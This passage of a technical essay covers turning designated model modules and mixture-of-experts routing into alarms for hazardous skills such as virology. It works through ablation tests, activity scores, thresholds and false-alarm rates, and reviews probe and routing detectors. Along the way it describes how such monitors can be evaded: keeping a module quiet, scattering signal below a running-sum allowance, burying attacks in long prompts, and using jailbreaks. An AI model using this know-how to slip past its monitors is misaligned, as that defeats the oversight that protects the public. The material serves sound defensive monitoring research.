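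Customers of a hosted model usually cannot change its weights, so testers who fine-tune the ablated model are using a stronger tool than most attackers have. That leaves a margin of safety, but a long prompt might still restore more of the skill than a short round of fine-tuning. An attacker could paste whole textbooks into the conversation for a capable model to reason from.

A commenter on the forum version of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether the method remains useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that it does, because the developer of a closed model could monitor the text that users supply, and an attacker who has to feed in millions of tokens of virology needs more compute than one whose model already knows the subject. An alarm has a further advantage, since the module would probably respond to the pasted text.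 Still, testers should give the ablated model reference documents, tools and time to reason, and report its score with these aids next to its score after fine-tuning.

### Silence in a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert often contributes exactly nothing to the output, because it runs only when the router selects it. Whether the complete model then matches the ablated one depends on how the router calculates its weights.

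Suppose the router gives three experts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the virology expert getting 0.2, and keeps only the top two. Some designs rescale the selected weights so that they add up to one. In these designs, the two general experts get 0.625 and 0.375, the same weights they would get if the virology expert did not exist, so the complete model and the ablated model produce the same output.

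Other designs keep the original weights of 0.5 and 0.3. If the developer deletes the virology expert from the router, the router recalculates the remaining weights as 0.625 and 0.375, so the ablated model behaves differently from the complete one even on a token where the virology expert never ran. Small differences like this across many layers could change the answer. The developer can avoid this by leaving the expert's score in the router and setting only its output to zero. GRAM doesn't have this problem because it simply adds the modules' outputs together.

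### The test sequence

A developer who wants to know whether a module could serve as an alarm needs results from both the ablated model and the complete one. A sensible order would be:

1. Ablate the module and measure the hazardous skill.
2. Measure unrelated skills in the same ablated model.
3. Fine-tune the ablated model on the hazardous subject and track how quickly the skill returns.
4. Restore the module and measure its activity on ordinary text.
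5. Measure its activity on harmless text close to the subject, such as advice on food hygiene or school biology.

In the first test, the rest of the model should be set up as it will be for users. The main GRAM results are for models with at most one module enabled, but a monitored model would probably run with all four. To test a virology alarm, the developer should ablate the virology module and leave the other three on, because the modules trained on nuclear physics and cybersecurity papers may hold some knowledge that helps with virology. Roland and colleagues do not report how much virology capability remains when only the other three are enabled.

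Measuring unrelated skills helps developers avoid mistaking a broken model for a successful removal. In the test on children's stories, DEMix had the lowest score of any method on removed topics, at 0.26. It also scored 0.25 on general stories, because each of its experts had to learn basic language separately. A developer who looked only at the removed topics would have picked the worst model in the comparison. The unrelated skills should include neighbouring subjects, since SGTM lowered its model's performance much more in medicine and chemistry than in general knowledge.

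Prediction loss can also exaggerate how much of a skill ablation has removed. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If ablation makes a bilingual model assign a very low probability to Spanish in general, the probability of the correct Spanish word might fall from one in a hundred to one in a million. This raises the loss from 4.6 to 13.8, even though the model may still rank that word above every other Spanish word. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their bilingual experiment by training a small adjustment to the model's output probabilities before measuring the loss. In the Wikipedia experiment, they also checked that the loss had risen broadly across biology words and that a few extreme values weren't driving the average.

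Fine-tuning helps to distinguish lost knowledge from suppressed knowledge. If the model recovers its virology knowledge after a few steps, the general weights probably still held much of it, but if recovery is slow, the model is probably learning the subject again. Because fine-tuning also teaches, even a model that had never seen a virology paper would improve somewhat. Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues therefore put filtered models through the same retraining. A frontier developer may not want to pay for a second full training run just for this comparison, but could make it with a smaller pair of models.

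The activity measurements then show whether the module's activity is low enough. They are most useful when the developer combines them with the ablation results, question by question. In the worked example, the complete model must answer correctly, and the ablated model get wrong, at least 35 of every hundred questions. The module must have contributed something on each of these. If its activity on some of them is no higher than on a recipe for lamb, a simple activity threshold would miss the skill even though the skill depends on the module.

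### Why an ablation result can mislead

Ablating one part of a network can change how the other parts behave. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues showed that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated for part of the loss.

The silent-module argument holds even if other layers compensate for the missing module. They would compensate in the same way if the module stayed silent in the complete model, so the ablated model's score already includes this effect. But compensation does make a high score harder to interpret. The complete model might rely mainly on the module for every virology question, even though other layers can take over when it is removed. An alarm on that module could then catch nearly all ordinary use of the skill and still miss someone who found a way to keep the module silent.

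More recent evidence suggests that larger models spread some functions over more components. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how language models turn the recognition of a sensitive topic into a refusal or a slanted answer. In the Qwen2.5 family, ablating the most important attention head had an effect 58 times weaker at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. In Phi-4-mini, a small model, ablating one head did not change the model's behaviour, but ablating 26 heads together removed 40% of its refusals in a test with 30 prompts.

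These results come from one researcher and concern refusal in models without designated modules. The trend with size may be different when training deliberately confines a subject to a module. Leakage fell as SGTM models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Still, a module that held a skill in a small model may not hold it equally well in a large one.

Ablation can also exaggerate how much the skill depends on the module. For example, the virology module might add the same small background signal to all text, and the rest of the network might have learned to rely on it. Setting the module to zero removes this signal along with the virology, so the model may fail because it lacks the signal rather than the virology. In normal use, the signal would stay in place, below the alarm threshold, and the model could use any virology stored elsewhere. Testing the capped model would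 reveal this, because the cap leaves low activity unchanged.

Another safeguard is to replace the module's output with what it produced on a similar harmless question. Frank uses this method, called interchange testing, on single attention heads. For example, he pairs a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. He runs the model on the sensitive question, replaces one head's activation with its activation from the control question, and measures how much the signal towards refusal weakens. He also does the reverse, to test whether the head's activation from the sensitive question is enough to strengthen that signal on the control. Applied to a virology module, the swap would keep any background signal and remove only what the module contributes specifically to virology.

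Different tests can also disagree about which component matters. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a popular tracing method could indicate which layer of a model seemed to store a fact, but was almost no help in predicting which layer to edit to change that fact. Frank found a similar disagreement in Qwen3-8B. Of the model's 1,152 attention heads, the one he identifies as the trigger for refusal ranked below 150th by its direct contribution to the output, sixth by the effect of ablating it, and first by interchange testing.

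That head also shows how a small contribution can have larger effects later in the model. Together, it and the heads that amplify its signal directly supplied less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output. Yet when Frank switched off the trigger head, the contributions of five of the six amplifying heads he tracked fell by 5% to 26%. The trigger head's overall influence was still small, since swapping its activation weakened the overall signal by only 1.1%. In a designated module, a weak signal in an early layer could likewise start important work in the general weights later on, and a monitor that adds up the size of the module's output would record very little.

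Designated modules avoid part of the problem that Hase and colleagues found, because the developer chooses the skill's location before training instead of searching for it afterwards. But the developer still needs to measure both the module's activity and the effect of ablating it.

### Larger models keep more of the skill

Roland and colleagues caution that, after ablation, larger GRAM models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, even though they fall further behind ordinary models of the same size. For an alarm, a model's absolute skill matters more than how far it falls behind an ordinary model.

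Suppose a small model scores 45% on the virology test with its module and 37% without it. Without the module, it keeps 12/20, or 60%, of its above-chance score. A much larger model scores 85% with its module and 49% without it, so it keeps 24/60, or 40%. By this measure, the skill is better localized in the larger model. But someone who can keep the larger model's module inactive still has a model that scores 49%, higher than the small model scores with its module on.

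The same thing could happen between generations of a frontier model. An ablated model might know more virology than an earlier complete model that its developer considered hazardous, because it knows more general biology and reasons better. So the developer needs to measure how much of the skill the module holds and also set a fixed limit on the ablated model's skill, based on the harm that level of skill could cause. If the ablated model exceeds the limit, an alarm on the module can't catch all dangerous use, however well the training worked.

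An average score doesn't show which questions the ablated model can still answer. A score of 45% could mean that the model fails all the specialist questions and answers only the easy ones, which might be harmless, or that it still answers some of the most dangerous questions because their answers follow from general chemistry. Testers should report results on the hazardous steps separately, and for skills such as offensive cybersecurity they should have the ablated model attempt whole tasks.

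### Testing each version again

The silent-module argument relies on comparing a complete model with the same model minus its module. Once the general weights change, the old ablation result applies only to the earlier version of the model. The most obvious change comes soon after the modules are trained, when the developer trains the text predictor to be an assistant. If the training examples include virology answers and the general weights learn from them, some of the skill will no longer depend on the module. Fine-tuning for a particular customer could have the same effect.

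Frank compared three generations of Qwen models, with 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters, and found that successive generations shared at most two of the 20 heads most involved in refusal. Refusals on political topics also fell from 33% to zero, while slanted answers became more common. According to Frank, no refusal-based benchmark detected this shift. An operator who kept monitoring the old heads in the new model would have been monitoring mostly the wrong ones.

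This is weaker evidence about designated modules than it appears. Developers often train a new generation from scratch and may change the number of layers, so there is little reason to expect a head in the same position to do the same job. The developer assigns a designated module its place in every version, so its location is always known. However, the module can still change in how much of the skill it holds and how active it is on ordinary text. A benchmark that tests only the complete model could miss both changes, because the model may answer virology questions equally well whether the knowledge is stored in the module or in the general weights.

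A comparison between versions is reliable only if the test set is large enough. Frank's leading candidate for the trigger head in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B was in layer 13 when he used 16 pairs of prompts and in layer 27 when he used 120, even though the model was the same. A developer who retested a module with only a few questions could mistake this kind of noise for a real change, or miss a real one.

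Repeating the tests can take little compute. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM experiment, fine-tuning for the maximum of 200 passes over half a million tokens processes about 100 million tokens per subject, less than 1% of the 16 billion in the original training run. A developer could run the ablation and activity tests after every update and repeat the fine-tuning before each release. A model that kept learning during deployment would be harder to handle, because its general weights could acquire virology knowledge from users between tests.

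## Turning module activity into a score and an alarm

Because an enabled GRAM module runs on every token, the operator has to choose a measure of its activity and a threshold for the alarm. Watts and Sokol suggest that a monitor should respond to heavy use of a virology module, or to any use if training has confined the skill to it well enough, though "any use" is well defined only if a router can skip the module.

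No one has published a test of such an alarm, so the strengths and weaknesses described below for each measure are inferred, and the numbers in the worked examples are invented. The experimental results come from trained probes and classifiers, which are relevant because their developers also have to combine token scores and choose thresholds.

### Three measures of activity

The simplest measure for a dense model is the output share. It compares the size of what the module adds at a layer with the size of everything added there:

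output share = ‖v‖ / (‖v‖ + ‖c‖)

Here v is the module's output and c is the combined output of the general MLP and any other modules. The length ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of v's squared entries. The activity aₜ for token t is the average share over all layers.

Suppose a layer's output has only two numbers. On a virology token, the general MLP adds (3, 4) and the module adds (4, −3). Both have length 5, so the output share is 5/10, or 0.5. On a token from the lamb recipe, the general MLP's output has length 9 and the module's has length 1, so the share is 0.1. The formula divides by the sum of the two lengths because the outputs can cancel when added. If the module had added (−3, −4) on the virology token, v + c would be zero, even though the module had completely changed the layer's output.

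The model has already computed both outputs, so this measure takes almost no extra compute. Its main weakness is that an output's size may not match its influence, since later layers can make no use of a large output or amplify a small one. The share also depends on what else is active. If a cybersecurity module raises the length of c from 5 to 15, the virology share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 although the virology module's output hasn't changed. Averaging over layers can also hide activity, since a share of 0.5 in one layer and 0.1 in 19 others averages 0.12. An operator can guard against the last two problems by recording ‖v‖ for each layer.

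In a mixture-of-experts model, the operator can instead read the router share, which is the total weight the router gives to the designated experts. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, write the weight of a selected expert i as

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the router's score for that expert and the sum covers only the k selected experts. Suppose the router picks two experts per token and gives scores of 2 and 0.5 to two general experts and 1 to the virology expert. It selects the experts with scores of 2 and 1. The router share for virology is exp(1) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 2.72 / 10.11, or about 0.27. If the virology expert's score fell to 0.4, the router would pick the other general expert instead and the share would drop to exactly 0.

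The router calculates these weights anyway, so reading them adds almost no computation. But a weight doesn't show how much the expert contributes, because an expert with a weight of 0.27 might produce a large output vector or a negligible one. Unless the operator also records the raw scores, an expert that narrowly missed selection looks the same as one that scored far lower.

The ablation divergence measures what the module does to the model's prediction. It compares the complete model's probabilities for the next token with those of the ablated model:

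ablation divergence = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w))

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The complete model gives token w the probability p(w), the ablated model gives it q(w), and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Take a vocabulary of three words. On a virology question, the complete model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is

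0.7 ln(3.5) + 0.2 ln(0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.33) ≈ 0.88 − 0.18 − 0.11 ≈ 0.58

On the recipe, the complete model gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the ablated model gives 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11, so the divergence is about 0.001.

This measure requires running the model a second time over the same text, which roughly doubles the computation. The operator also has to decide how much of the conversation to run without the module. Switching the module off only for the current token misses virology that it supplied at earlier tokens and attention carried forward. If the module is off for the whole conversation, the measure counts that contribution, but the second run needs its own stored activations for every earlier token.

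The version that takes more compute also bounds how much ablating the module can change the model's answers. If D is the expected sum of the divergences over an answer, then the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer to a virology question, differs between the complete and the ablated model by at most √(D/2). A total of 0.02 limits the difference to 10 percentage points. But small divergences add up over a long answer. At 0.001 per token, a 500-token answer has a total of 0.5, which raises the limit to 50 percentage points, too loose to be reassuring.

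The ablation divergence can also be low on a virology question if the ablated model can answer it from leaked knowledge, even though the output share might still be high. The divergence can be high for reasons unrelated to virology. For example, a module trained on journal articles may have learned their style as well as their content, so switching it off could change the model's wording on any academic text.

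Given these differences, an operator could screen all traffic with a measure that needs little computation and calculate the ablation divergence only where that measure is high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used this kind of arrangement, called a cascade, to detect attempts to extract help with weapons. In one version, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Running the ablated model on 10% of traffic would add roughly 10% to the computation instead of 100%.

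### From tokens to requests

An operator acts on a request, so the token values have to become one score. The maximum takes the highest aₜ and the mean takes the average. A running sum accumulates activity above an allowance k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + aₜ − k)

The running sum starts at zero, rises when the module's activity exceeds an allowance, k, and falls back towards zero when activity is lower. The alarm goes off if the sum passes a limit. Without the allowance, every long recipe would eventually trigger the alarm.

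This example compares three requests of 1,000 tokens each, with module activity measured by output share. Ordinary tokens have an activity of 0.1. The first request, the recipe, includes one stray word, perhaps "bacteria", at 0.5. The second contains 20 consecutive virology tokens at 0.5, and the third stays at 0.2 throughout. The allowance k is 0.15. The last column gives the highest average activity over any 20 consecutive tokens.

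| Request | Maximum | Mean | Highest running sum | Highest 20-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with one stray word | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Short burst | 0.50 | 0.108 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Faint use throughout | 0.20 | 0.200 | 50 | 0.20 |

The maximum gives the burst and the recipe the same score, and a threshold high enough to exclude the stray word also misses the faint use. The mean easily detects the faint use but barely detects the burst, because the means of ordinary recipes probably differ by more than 0.008. A running sum with a limit of 3 separates both the burst and the faint use from the recipe.

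However, the same running sum misses bursts of eight tokens or fewer, and any activity below 0.15 however long it lasts. It also misses active tokens that are too spread out. Each active token adds 0.35 and each ordinary one subtracts 0.05, so the sum never builds up if only one token in every eight is active. Real virology text may have this pattern, since the module that Roland and colleagues tested on the herpes sentence helped mainly with a few specialist words. A smaller allowance would help, but would also let the sum build up on more ordinary text.

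Google DeepMind found the same weaknesses in probes for cyberattack requests (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The team hid attack requests in very long prompts filled with code. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of them. Two probes that used maximum scores missed none, but they flagged 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with under 2% of harmless short ones. The probe the team selected for further tests took the highest weighted average over ten-token windows. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. The last column of the table uses the unweighted version of this rule, which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) calls the maximum of rolling means.

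Windows are also useful for biology questions. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes often flagged harmless expert discussions because of a few sensitive terms. They averaged scores over 16-token windows and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows. They also penalized uneven scores on harmless conversations during training. The resulting probe detected about 36% more harmful exchanges than a strong earlier probe when both flagged 1% of harmless ones. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the eight highest may all come from one passage. The scoring rule might also help less with module activity, because He and colleagues trained their probe to suit it.

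A maximum-based alarm is more likely to go off by mistake on a longer request. If each harmless token has a one in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the alarm goes off on 0.1% of 100-token requests and 63% of 100,000-token requests. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that get stuck repeating themselves. A monitor that flagged tokens at random, tuned to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses, raised one on 32% of one model's failed responses only because those ran to the length limit. An operator could set separate thresholds for short and long requests, or compare each request with ordinary text of similar length.

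The same problem arises when an AI agent makes many requests to complete one task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. If the attempts are not independent, the rate can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore has to calibrate the alarm on whole tasks.

### One million requests

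Even a good alarm for virology will mostly flag people who are doing nothing wrong. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests. Ten are misuse, 2,000 are legitimate specialist requests, and the other 997,990 are ordinary. The alarm detects 90% of skill use, whether legitimate or not, and goes off on 0.1% of ordinary requests. It produces:

- 9 alarms for misuse
- 1,800 alarms for legitimate specialist work
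- about 998 false alarms on ordinary requests

That makes about 2,807 alarms. Of these, 1,809, or 64%, are real uses of the skill, so the alarm is fairly good at detecting the skill. Only nine, or about 0.3%, are misuse. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each alarm, finding those nine would take about 140 hours.

Making the module quieter on ordinary text would help with the first percentage much more than with the second:

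| False-alarm rate on ordinary requests | Total alarms | Share that are skill use | Share that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,789 | 15% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 2,807 | 64% | 0.32% |
| 0.01% | 1,909 | 95% | 0.47% |
| 0% | 1,809 | 100% | 0.50% |

Even with no false alarms, 199 of every 200 alarms would come from legitimate specialists. Improving the module cannot lower this share, because it depends on the ratio of specialists to attackers.

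A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is realistic for trained classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. But their developers trained those classifiers to separate harmful from harmless content. Nobody knows whether a virology module would activate rarely enough on ordinary text to keep false alarms to 0.1% while still detecting 90% of skill use.

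### Adding a second signal

Suppose the operator runs a second check on each alarm, and this check fires on 90% of the misuse cases and 5% of the other alarms. On average, it keeps 8.1 of the nine misuse cases and about 140 of the other 2,798 alarms. Misuse rises from 0.3% of all alarms to about 5.5% of the remaining 148, and review time falls from 140 hours to about seven. However, the alarm and the check together catch 81% of misuse, while the alarm alone catches 90%.

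The improvement depends on the ratio between the two rates. The second signal is 90/5, or 18, times as likely to fire on misuse as on a false alarm, so it multiplies the odds of misuse by 18, from 9:2,798 to 162:2,798. A third signal would raise the share of misuse among the remaining alarms to about 51% if, among alarms that passed the second check, it was also 18 times as likely to fire on misuse as on a false alarm.

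That condition is hard to meet because signals are often correlated. A developer might test a second signal on all harmless traffic and find that it fires 5% of the time. If it mainly responds to biological vocabulary, it will fire far more often on harmless requests that have already activated a virology module. If it fires on 60% of those requests, about 1,679 harmless alarms would remain alongside the 8.1 misuse cases, and misuse would make up only 0.48% of the total. The second check would mostly repeat the first. The 5% in the earlier example is the rate among harmless requests that have already set off the alarm, not among all harmless traffic.

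Correlation between the two signals has a different effect on misuse cases. When an operator requires both signals to fire, it helps if they detect the same attacks. If each detects 90% of misuse, the alarm catches 90% when their detections overlap completely, but only 81% when they are independent. When either signal alone can raise the alarm, it is better if they miss different attacks. The same two signals together miss 1% of misuse if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

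So the second signal should respond to something other than the topic. Calculating the ablation divergence on requests with a high output share can confirm that the module affects the output, but both measures also respond to legitimate virology. The customer's permissions, a probe for harmful intent, or a language model that reads the whole conversation would add more information. Watts and Sokol also propose checking whether a hazardous module is active at the same time as modules for deception or long-term planning, which they expect to be very rare in harmless use.

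Some evidence suggests that different kinds of monitor complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues used a language model to judge the 8% of requests on which their probe was least certain. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. A designated module could replace the probe in such a system, but it is unknown how its errors would overlap with the other monitor's.

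### Setting the threshold

The operator should choose the threshold using requests that were not used to train the module or design the score. To allow false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary requests, the operator could score 100,000 of them and set t to the 101st highest score, so that at most 100 exceed it. The sample should consist of whole requests of realistic length and include harmless text formatted like the module's training data, such as journal articles on other subjects.

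Small samples cannot support a strict limit. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to be confident, with error probability δ, that the false-alarm rate is at most α:

m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 cases for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for the 0.1% in the example. With only that many cases, the operator would have to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample, which might be too high to catch much skill use. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same confidence. The cases also have to be independent, so 3,000 nearly identical requests from one customer would not be enough.

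A threshold can meet its false-alarm limit on one set of requests and exceed it on another. De Negri and colleagues set their threshold to allow alarms on 5% of healthy responses. The alarm rates were between 4.5% and 5.6% on new responses from the same sources, and below 1% on two unfamiliar sources. Gao's monitors used an AI agent's activations to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

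Gao's experiment also shows why a good overall score is not enough. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases, and so considers the test too small to be conclusive. Still, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

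AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm goes off. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that flagged only the last token of a response that reached the length limit. Its AUROC was 0.999 or higher in two of the three models and just under that in the third, yet it could never give a warning in time to intervene. For a virology alarm, developers should report how much of the answer the model has written when the alarm first goes off.

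A designated module adds a constraint that ordinary classifiers don't have. The alarm threshold t must be low enough that the model isn't too capable in tests where its module activity is capped at t. It must also be high enough to avoid too many false alarms on ordinary traffic. If false alarms require t to be at least 0.25, but the capped model is too capable at anything above 0.18, no threshold meets both requirements. The operator then needs a module that is less active on ordinary traffic, a better measure of its activity, or a different monitor.

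One threshold is unlikely to suit every deployment. A vaccine laboratory might send 1,000 requests a day, of which 600 are about virology. If the alarm detects 90% of virology requests, it would go off 540 times a day on normal work. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but the alarm might then miss an attacker inside the laboratory whose requests activate the module no more than a colleague's do. The operator could log virology activity and reserve immediate alarms for the cybersecurity module, which the laboratory has little reason to use. Languages and file types may also need separate thresholds if the module's normal activity differs between them. Lv and colleagues similarly calibrate their routing scores for each deployment.

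The operator also has to decide which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on unrelated harmless prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, and 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* instead set maximum false-alarm rates on several collections of prompts and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The second approach may suit a module alarm better, because the operator can set one limit for recipes and another for school biology.

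### What to record

For each alarm, the operator should record the model version, the measure and threshold, the activity of every module, and the position of the token that set it off. Separate scores for the question and the answer would help identify refused requests. The log should also include the result of any second check, the customer's permissions, and the reviewer's decision. Storing token scores without the text would protect users' privacy, but reviewers could not judge misuse from the scores alone.

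The operator also needs records of requests that did not set off the alarm, because reviewing alarms shows how many were justified but not what the alarm missed. In the example of a million requests, the alarm missed 201 uses of the skill among the roughly 997,000 requests that did not set it off. A random sample of 10,000 of those requests would contain about two of the missed uses, and would almost certainly not contain the one missed case of misuse. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would find more missed uses if their scores tend to be close to it. To measure how well the alarm detects misuse, the operator would have to send the live system test requests written by people trying to get real hazardous help.

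## Reading expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model selects which experts process each token. An operator can record these choices with almost no extra computation and see which parts of the model processed a request. The choices are discrete because an expert, unlike a GRAM module, either runs on a token or contributes nothing. Many current models already have routers, including some in the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini families, so researchers can study routing without training a new kind of model.

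Specialization in these models emerges during training, so nobody knows in advance which experts a virology question will activate, or whether a recipe will activate the same ones. Most published work on routing as a safety signal compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, which is closer to detecting misuse than to detecting the use of a skill, as the alarm is meant to do.

### Counting tokens per expert

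In symbols, the router's selection for token t in one layer is

Sₜ = TopK(zₜ, k)

Here zₜ is the list of the router's scores and Sₜ is the set of the k highest-scoring experts. The load of expert i is the number of tokens in the prompt that the router sends to it:

ℓᵢ = Σₜ 1[i ∈ Sₜ]

The bracket equals 1 if expert i is in Sₜ and 0 otherwise. In a layer with 64 experts, of which eight run on each token, a 100-token prompt produces 800 assignments whatever its subject, so only their distribution among the experts is informative. An even split would give each expert 12.5 tokens. If one expert handles 60 tokens of a virology question and three tokens of a recipe of the same length, its load is a useful signal.

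The load ignores the weights that the router gives to the selected experts, but this may lose little information in some models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, runs four of 32 experts on each token. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that the model's top expert had, on average, only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. With weights that close, knowing which experts ran is nearly as informative as knowing the weights.

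The load also does not depend on the order of the tokens. Twenty virology tokens in a long prompt produce the same count whether they are consecutive or scattered, and either way they are a small share of the total. A detector based on loads therefore has the same weakness as the mean activity score, which barely rose in response to a short burst.

### Detecting harmful prompts from GPU activity

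Lv and colleagues designed RouteScan (May 2026) for an outside regulator who needs to check a hosted model without seeing users' prompts, the model's answers, its internal activations or the router's choices. RouteScan estimates each expert's load from the GPUs, the chips that run the model. A GPU divides its work among many parallel threads and launches more of them for an expert with more tokens to process. Lv and colleagues compared thread counts with loads recorded in software on OLMoE, a small open model, and found that all 4,923 expert calls fell along a straight line.

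RouteScan collects the thread counts while the model processes the prompt, before the model generates any output. It converts them into each expert's share of the work in its layer, and also computes four numbers per layer that describe how widely the work is spread. One of these is the effective number of experts, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the shares. It is 2 when two experts split the work equally and about 1.4 when they split it 90% to 10%.

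A selection step keeps the features that consistently separate harmful from harmless prompts across several training benchmarks. A linear classifier then combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1. Lv and colleagues chose a simple classifier because a more flexible one might learn patterns in the training benchmarks that do not carry over to new prompts.

The researchers tested RouteScan on four open models (OLMoE, GPT-OSS 20B, and small versions of DeepSeek and Qwen), each on two types of GPU. In each test, they left one benchmark of harmful prompts out of the training data and measured how well the detector worked on it. The table gives the range over the eight model and GPU combinations. Accuracy is the share of prompts the detector classified correctly with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

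| Benchmark left out | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.999 | 92.5–98.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8–94.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.6–92.5% |

The AUROC values are high for a detector that measures only how busy each expert was, but the accuracy figures are less encouraging. In the worst case, OLMoE on CatHarmfulQA, the detector misclassified about 15% of a set in which half the prompts were harmful. Real traffic contains very few attackers, so an operator would need a much stricter threshold, and Lv and colleagues do not report how many harmful prompts RouteScan detects at a false-alarm rate such as 0.1%. With AdvBench left out, OLMoE's accuracy was 94.0% on one type of GPU and 98.5% on the other, which suggests that an operator should recalibrate the detector after changing hardware.

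Lv and colleagues also tested the detector on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They trained it on plain harmful prompts and on prompts disguised by one jailbreak method, AutoDAN, then tested it on two methods it had not seen, using the Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the test with the lowest AUROC, 0.954, accuracy was only 84.7%. The detector still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the threshold from the training data no longer suited the new prompts.

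Lv and colleagues also tested whether the thread counts would reveal what users had written. They created medical prompts from synthetic clinical notes and trained a model to reconstruct each prompt from its thread counts. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals and never recovered an exact name, date or clinical value. However, a probe trained to recognize prompts about cancer reached an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario it had not seen. This suggests that expert loads carry some information about a prompt's subject, although the probe was too unreliable to identify individual patients' conditions. Only about half of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

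### What the detector may have learned

Lv and colleagues made each harmless prompt by replacing only the harmful words in a harmful one. They argue that the two prompts then differ only in harmful intent, but replacing those words usually changes the topic as well. If "explain how to build a bomb" becomes "explain how to build a birdhouse", a detector can separate the two by responding to explosives and carpentry. It would then flag a historian's question about how armies cleared unexploded bombs after a war.

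The jailbreak tests have a similar problem. They compared all three jailbreak methods against the same harmless prompts, so those prompts cannot have had each method's disguise. Disguises such as role-play or code add a lot of unusual text, and the detector could have responded to that text rather than to the harmful request. To rule this out, Lv and colleagues would need to test harmless requests in the same disguises.

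A better test would vary topic and intent separately. For virology, it would include harmful and harmless questions both about viruses and about another topic. RouteScan should score the vaccine researcher's questions differently from the attacker's if it detects intent, but will score them similarly if it mainly detects topic.

### Topic and intent

Other evidence suggests that routing in ordinary models depends more on a prompt's topic than on its intent. In a small study, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) recorded how often the router in Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with 32 layers of eight experts, chose each of the 256 experts. The study found only modest differences between harmful and harmless prompts. The router chose 22 experts noticeably less often for harmful prompts and 18 noticeably more often, with no large difference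 for the other 216. Tokens were spread about equally widely in both groups, with 174 experts covering 80% of the routing for harmful prompts and 176 for harmless ones.

This was a course project with ten prompts in each group, and Siddiky set the cut-off for a noticeable difference after inspecting the data. With so few prompts, some of the 40 differences might also appear between two random sets of harmless questions. Siddiky also estimated how much a small change in the router's weights for each expert would affect the model's predictions, and the two groups were similar on this measure for 245 of the 256 experts.

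Marbut and colleagues used more data, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts for each of three models. They counted how often each expert was the router's top choice on the last five tokens of a prompt. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, the counts differed greatly between harmful and harmless prompts for a few experts and barely differed for most. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over more experts. An operator might therefore expect to monitor only a few experts in GPT-OSS.

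But GPT-OSS uses four experts per token and weights them almost equally. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four instead of only the top one, the apparent concentration largely disappeared. The entropy of the routing frequencies rose by 38%, which means the selections were spread much more evenly. A monitor that records only the top expert would misrepresent which parts of this model a prompt uses.

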